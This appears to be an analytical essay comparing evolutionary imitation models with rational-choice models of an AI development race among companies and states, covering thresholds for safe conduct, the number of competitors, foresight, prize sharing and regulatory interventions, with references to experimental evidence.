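The paper hypothesizes that the models picked up real-world distrust of regulators from their training data. They may instead have misunderstood the payoffs. In half of the settings, even an unsafe product was worth 0.8 to the user and refusing it was worth nothing, so a user who understood the payoffs would always adopt it when trust was unconditional. GPT-4o often refused anyway when enforcement costs were high.

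Two models gave opposite answers about the same policy, so the experiment cannot show whether real users would respond well to public information about regulators. It is better evidence against letting a language model choose between regulatory schemes, and the paper warns against automating governance.

### From players to laboratories and states

The prize in the experiment with people was worth £2, and players could earn a bonus of at most £5. Small stakes do not necessarily make an experiment worthless. *Economic Games on the Internet* compared online games played without stakes with the same games played for up to a dollar, and found little difference except when players only decided how much to give away.

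People may cooperate less when more money is at stake. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found this pattern among game show contestants. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, note that most studies find no strong effect of stakes on cooperation, but their own participants cooperated less at higher stakes when each person faced several different amounts.

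Those results suggest that laboratories would be more careless than the participants. But unlike cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, playing SAFE also protects a player's own winnings. With billions at stake instead of £2, a company might be much more wary of a 90% risk of losing everything than the participants were.

Laboratories and states also make decisions in groups. According to *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, many experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma have found that groups compete more than individuals do. Experience can reverse this difference. Kagel and McGee (2016), in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, found that two-person teams started out less cooperative than individuals but soon became more cooperative. Cooper and Kagel, in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's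 Dilemma Games*, found that teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals and had more stable cooperation.

Participants in the race experiment played only once, so they could not learn from earlier races. Companies that release one model after another can, but states competing for a single decisive lead might not be able to.

Leaders may react much like other people in some respects. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, describe a review of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Only 19 of 162 effects differed significantly between the two groups. That makes it more plausible that executives and officials would also follow their rivals' example. But we can't infer from any of this how large the effect would be when a decision passes through lawyers, investors and safety staff.

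Language models are an even poorer substitute for AI labs and states than human participants are, because their choices changed too much with the prompt and the model. The tests are more relevant to AI agents that companies might one day use to make decisions in a development race, but researchers would then need to test the particular model and instructions in use.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, such as greater transparency and credible commitments to safety. Their experiment cannot show that these policies would work, because every participant faced the same competition and only the risk varied. Researchers could test this directly by giving the loser a share of the prize, or letting players make a binding agreement before the race, and comparing how often players chose UNSAFE with and without the change.

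## Whether imitation dynamics suit a race among a few strategic actors

People in the race experiment tended to follow their rival's last move. The evolutionary models instead assume that developers compare payoffs and copy whoever earns more. That assumption is doubtful for leading AI companies and governments. There are only a handful of them, not 100, and they employ people to predict what rivals will do. The race that worries them most may happen only once, in which case they could not watch earlier races and copy the winners. A bad enough disaster would also leave nobody to learn from it. The models' results are also averages over a very long run, which a race lasting a few years may never approach.

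The calculations below use the basic game's payoffs for short races to show how much some of these doubts matter. They are not from Han and colleagues' papers unless noted.

### Fewer developers

The copying threshold of 78% in the worked example assumes a large population. When only a few developers race in pairs, the exact condition for a population of size Z applies instead. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) proved in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* that this condition does not depend on how often players experiment or on the selection intensity β. If a small population size puts a strategy at a disadvantage, more experimentation therefore cannot reverse it.

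With the prize payoffs used earlier for short races, the condition becomes Z − 2 > s(1 − p_r)(3Z − 2), or

p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/(s(3Z − 2)).

The table gives this threshold for s = 1.5. The last two columns show how often everyone is safe in the long run, using the full payoffs of the worked example, β = 0.1, and only the strategies AS and AU.

| Developers | Safe conduct spreads above | Time all safe at 80% risk | Time all safe at 90% risk |
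|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 5% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 6% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 11% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 33% | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.78 | over 99% | over 99% |

Shrinking the population from 100 to five therefore reverses the model's prediction for an 80% risk. With only two developers, carelessness has the advantage at any risk below 100%.

With only two developers, imitation can spread a serious mistake. At a risk of 90%, two safe developers earn 51 each. If one becomes careless, its expected payoff falls to about 15, but its rival's falls to 0.6. A rival that imitates by comparing these payoffs will probably become careless too. In a large population, the safe rival could also see many other safe developers earning about 51.

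Economists know this effect from markets where firms choose how much to produce. A firm that expands its output lowers the price for everyone, but it sells more than its rivals at that price, so it looks successful and others copy it. Radi describes a 1989 result by Schaffer that, for two firms with identical, constant marginal costs, only the fully competitive quantity is evolutionarily stable, although both firms would earn more by producing less.

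A rational player would not copy the mistake unless it cared mainly about being ahead. Some governments may feel that way about a military technology. A state that wanted only to maximise its lead would prefer a payoff of 15 against its rival's 0.6 to a payoff of 51 each. For two such states, the threshold of 1 would be correct even though neither imitates the other. This motive is much less plausible for companies that answer to shareholders.

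The formula also assumes that each company runs a separate race against each of the others. If all compete in one race for one prize, a safe company wins nothing whenever any rival is careless. Careless companies then always look more successful, so carelessness spreads at any level of risk below 100%, however many companies there are.

Having few developers can also favour safety. In a long race without detection, CS spreads when the risk exceeds 25% in a large population, 19% among five developers, and zero between two. A CS developer that meets an AU rival earns the same income without bearing the rival's risk, and this advantage matters more when there are few other developers to meet. As before, the result depends on exempting CS from setbacks. Without the exemption, CS and AU would earn the same against each other, so two developers would imitate each other at random.

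### Two developers who think ahead

Suppose instead that two developers each choose AS or AU for a whole short race, know the payoffs, and expect the other to reason the same way. As in the dilemma zone analysis, a developer gains by being careless against a safe rival only when the risk p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67% at s = 1.5. Above that threshold, mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual carelessness until the risk reaches about 99%, or 98% if others detect careless conduct half the time.

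The next table compares these equilibria with the predictions for imitators.

| Risk of a setback | 100 imitators | Five imitators | Two rational developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 67% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| 67% to 78% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Both SAFE or both UNSAFE |
| 78% to 85% | SAFE | UNSAFE | Both SAFE or both UNSAFE |
| 85% to 99% | SAFE | SAFE | Both SAFE or both UNSAFE |
| Above 99% | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE |

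Imitation and rational choice predict the same outcome below 67%, which includes the innovation zone and much of the dilemma zone. Above that, either of two outcomes is consistent with rational choice. Under imitation, which of the two occurs depends on chance in the copying process, whereas rational developers might be able to reach the better one by talking to each other.

How much talking would help depends on how much the developers trust each other. At a risk of 70%, a developer should be safe only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will be, but at a risk of 90% it needs to be only 17% sure. These thresholds equal the tipping points in the replicator equation, because the probability a developer assigns to its rival being safe enters the calculation in the same way as the share of safe developers in a large population.

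Risk dominance therefore also has a meaning for rational players. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or careless should choose safety when the risk exceeds 78%. The formula for a large population of imitators therefore also describes two rational developers who know nothing about each other, and it describes them better than the exact formula for two imitators does.

A promise to be safe might not raise a rival's confidence very much, because a developer would want its rival to be safe, and so would make the promise, whether or not it planned to keep it. At a risk of 70%, even a careless developer earns about 46 against a safe rival, compared with 23 against a careless one. This is a reason to want inspections or other evidence, even when two safe developers would have no reason to cheat.

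*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which two sides either pause or build superintelligence. If winning is worth V, a catastrophe costs D and its probability is p, building against a rival that has paused pays only when (1 − p)V > pD. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt when

p > V/(V + D).

If a catastrophe were nine times as bad as winning is good, this limit would be 10%. The race game's limit is much higher, at 67%, mainly because a careless developer in that game can lose only its own earnings. The essay argues that a treaty in a Stag Hunt would not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

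Some company leaders have described preferences that fit a Stag Hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce its model. These statements don't bind either company, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

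### The temptation to cut corners at the end

Foresight can also make safe conduct harder to sustain. In the analysis above, developers can choose only to be safe or careless for the whole race, but a real company could change course partway through.

In the worked example, a developer that skips precautions in just two rounds finishes in 99 rounds instead of 100 and wins the whole prize. Its risk of a setback depends on the share of rounds in which it skipped precautions, so the risk is only 1.8% even when the maximum is 90%. It earns about 100 per round, compared with 51 for staying safe. If it skips them in the last two rounds, a CS rival can't respond in time.

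Both developers can work this out, so each would want to start cutting corners slightly before the other. Cooperation can unravel in the same way in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. The imitation models avoid this problem only because no developer in them plays such a strategy. If one did, the models' predictions of safe conduct at high risk might not hold.

The temptation comes partly from the rule for setbacks. The last tests before a release are often the most important, so skipping only those could carry much more than 2% of the total risk. A developer also rarely knows exactly how far it is from the finish. But a company that has been careful for years could still be tempted to rush the final stage, which a model of fixed strategies cannot show.

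### One race, and perhaps no second chance

At a risk of 90%, the model with 100 developers predicts safe conduct more than 99% of the time, but this long-run average is a poor guide to an industry that starts out careless, because imitation takes time. With β = 0.1, when a single developer in such an industry tries being safe, the practice spreads to all the others only about once in 6,600 attempts. If someone tried once a month, the change would take about 550 years on average. Antal and colleagues give the same warning about games with two stable outcomes, where a population can stay at one of them for so long that long-run averages are of little use.

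A small industry changes much faster. Among five careless developers, about one attempt in six succeeds, and the industry could reach its long-run pattern within a few years. But it is less certain to be safe than the large population, for which the model gives a clear prediction that would take centuries to come true.

The delay matters most if a catastrophe could stop AI development for good. If each failed attempt were followed by a 1% chance of such a catastrophe, an industry of five would become safe before it happened about 95% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for an industry of 100, even though the larger industry's stationary distribution is almost entirely safe.

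Imitators would also have trouble learning about such a catastrophe. If a failure ended the race for everybody, the only careless developers anyone could observe would be those that had not yet caused one. Carelessness would appear to earn 152, compared with 0.6 for a safe rival, at every level of risk, and it would keep spreading until the disaster happened. A developer with foresight could at least act on a forecast of the disaster.

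*Racing to Ruin* models two firms with this kind of foresight. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop, after which it cannot start again. Advancing raises its profits and lowers its rival's, but exposes both to a disaster that would permanently end all profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have.

Each firm compares the rate at which further development would raise its future profits with the rate at which it risks disaster. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% if its rival stood still. The firm continues if the chance of disaster in that month is 1%, but at 3% it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point at which the two rates are equal. A firm can safely stop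 there because it knows its rival will notice and has no reason to go on alone.

In this model, neither firm needs a history of past races or an example to copy, so it fits a single race for a decisive technology much better than an imitation model does. But it depends on the firms being able to see what each other is doing. If they learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

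The outcome also depends on trust. In an extension, each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then make matters worse, although much faster detection improves them, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait until it knows before stopping.

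### The evidence for imitation

Tom Lenaerts, who helped develop the race model, has also tested whether people imitate. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions*, reviewed earlier experiments and found mixed evidence. Some studies found that people imitated successful players, others found no imitation, and one concluded that reputation explained people's choices better than imitation did.

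Their own experiment had 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, who played a Prisoner's Dilemma against four neighbours for 50 rounds. All of them saw what their neighbours did, but only 80 also saw how much the neighbours earned. If people copy their more successful neighbours, the two groups should behave differently.

Overall cooperation was similar in both groups, falling from about 50% to about 30% within roughly ten rounds. The detailed analysis found that people who could see earnings were somewhat less cooperative and tended to copy neighbours who earned more than they did, more so when the gap was larger. This tendency supports the basic idea of the Fermi rule, at least for people who can see others' payoffs and have little other information.

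The prediction that imitation leads to fully competitive output can also hold in experiments where it should fail in theory. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) showed that, in theory, if firms' fixed costs differ even slightly, any outcome in which all firms act alike should occur some of the time. In the paper's experiments, however, the competitive outcome remained a good predictor of what people did.

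None of these participants ran a company with a strategy department. A laboratory can see its rivals' products and some of their revenue, but it often can't see which precautions they skipped, and it may not know for years whether skipping them was a good idea. This would make it hard to copy rivals' safety practices based on their payoffs.

### Where copying is more plausible

Defenders of the models can fairly reply that leading laboratories do not calculate equilibria either. Nobody knows the true risk or the value of the prize, and executives facing an unfamiliar decision may well look at what successful competitors have done. How much they do this is uncertain. The evolutionary model fitted to the race experiment needed so much noise that it hardly explained people's choices.

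The models fit better outside the frontier. If there are hundreds of AI races, as the team argued in The Conversation, many involve small firms that build similar products, see which ones prosper and can try again after a failure. With ten such firms racing in pairs, the copying threshold is within about three percentage points of its value for a large population. Repeated races also make it more reasonable to judge a strategy by its average payoff.

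Copying could also happen inside a large developer, where teams may adopt the methods of colleagues whose projects went well. This changes the results, because colleagues face the same competitor. At a risk of 90%, a team that cut corners against a safe rival would earn about 15 while its safe colleagues earned 51, so they would have no reason to copy it. Teams would not copy a mistake just because it hurt the rival even more, and safe conduct, once established on both sides, would be stable at risks above 67%, as it is for rational developers.

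Experiments can test whether people prefer to learn from colleagues or competitors. Grujić and Lenaerts describe an earlier study of a market game by Apesteguia and colleagues, which found that people imitated when they had information about the success of their competitors rather than of people in the same position elsewhere. If managers did the same, learning inside the company would do less to correct the models.

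*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, which Han and Lenaerts also co-wrote, acknowledges that evolutionary game theory "largely abstracts away from the cognitive mechanisms that generate behaviour". It cites models that add some of these mechanisms, for instance by letting players recognise each other's intentions or reason about what would have happened otherwise. Nearly all of that work concerns cooperation in simpler games. A race model with such players could show whether a developer would still fall behind a rival whose intentions it understood.

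### What more competitors do

Rational-choice models and imitation models give similar results about competition, for partly different reasons. In *The AGI race and existential risk*, by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

In the race game of Han and colleagues, more competitors in a race make it likelier that one of them is careless and takes the prize. That is a statement about which strategies people copy, but rational developers face the same pressure. If N of them compete in one short race, all being safe is an equilibrium only when

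p_r > 1 − 1/(Ns).

At s = 1.5, the limit rises from 67% with two developers to 87% with five. A developer that cuts corners wins the whole prize, and the share it gives up shrinks as the number of competitors grows.

The size of the race and the size of the industry have different effects. Adding competitors to each race makes carelessness more attractive under both approaches. If companies still race in pairs, however, a larger industry makes it easier for care to spread by imitation, because safe companies have more safe rivals to do well against. A merger between two frontier companies would change both sizes.

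Gan also finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given level of research does not depend on how many there are. If each laboratory adds its own danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. By contrast, in Polborn's earlier model of dangerous technologies, also a rational-choice model, adding competitors beyond two made the outcome less reckless.

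*The AGI race and existential risk* also identifies a critical number of firms, above which they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The race game has a milder version of this problem, since a developer facing a careless rival does better to be careless too, at almost any level of risk. But the most a developer can lose in that game is its earnings, so the game understates how bad a race could be for those who take part.

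Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. More resources make a catastrophe less likely below the critical number and more likely above it. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda suggests governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The basic race game can't be used to test this suggestion because the developers in it have no budgets.

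The two approaches differ more about what one careful company can achieve. In the rational-choice model, if a company can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, since they have less reason to hurry. In a short race with imitation, a company that stays safe alone loses the prize, so the others don't copy it. Gan's result lies in between, because rivals respond to one laboratory's restraint but slow down only partly. The exception among imitators is an influential hub, which others copy because it looks successful, not because its restraint gives them less reason to race.

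### Weak points of rational-choice models

Rational-choice models fit a race between two governments more naturally than imitation dynamics do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models such a race between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both would gain most from cooperation, yet each does better by sabotaging the other. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the competition worse. The conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries.

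But a government is not a single person with stable aims. A ruling party also wants to stay in power, and may make short-term choices that are bad for the country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two countries that might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, lists this among its limitations. Its model also does not follow decisions over time, and assumes that the race ends when one side succeeds. Evolutionary models at least allow many players and changes of strategy.

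Foresight also requires information that nobody has. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* know exactly how the danger rises as the technology advances, and in the basic version each knows that the other is rational. When Fudenberg and Koh weaken the assumption about rationality, the result depends on how much the firms trust each other, which theory cannot determine. Experiments on how people respond to a rival's moves would be useful whichever kind of model researchers prefer.

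### If the winner does not take everything

Whether a model assumes imitation or rational choice matters less if the prize is shared. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, and asks when profit-sharing schemes would reduce competitive pressure in practice. The next table gives a theoretical answer for the short race at s = 1.5. It counts only the prize and assumes that the runner-up keeps a quarter of it, whatever happens to the winner.

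| | Winner takes all | Runner-up keeps a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe conduct spreads among 100 imitators above | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Among five imitators | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Between two imitators | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Two rational developers can both stay safe above | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| They can no longer both stay careless above | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With a shared prize, rational developers have two possible outcomes only when the risk is between 56% and 67%. Above that range, each does better by being safe whatever the other does, so both choose safety without having to trust or negotiate with each other. The two kinds of imitators and the rational developers still behave differently, but over a much smaller range of risks.

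### Comparing interventions

Han and colleagues use their models mainly to compare interventions, and some of these comparisons also hold for rational developers. For example, detection that affects only market income makes almost no difference in a short race, whether developers imitate each other or choose rationally, because the prize matters much more than that income.

Sanctions that let a safe developer overtake a careless one also work under both. In the earlier example, where the punisher lost 0.2 in speed and its target lost 1, the punisher earned 82 against a careless rival, which earned only 1.5. A rational developer would choose to be a punisher whatever its rival did. It would do so even at a risk of 10%, where two punishers earn 51 each but two careless developers would earn 69 each, so the problem of over-regulation also remains.

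When there are only two developers, voluntary commitments do better if the developers have foresight than if they imitate each other. At a risk of 60%, a developer that accepts a conditional agreement and punishes breaches (PS) earns 31 if its rival refuses and 51 if its rival also plays PS. Refusing (AU-out) earns 31 in both cases, so a rational developer that expected any chance of agreement would accept. Two imitators would see no difference in earnings, because a developer that accepts and one that refuses always earn the same when they meet. It takes at least three developers for anyone to see that those who reach an agreement earn more.
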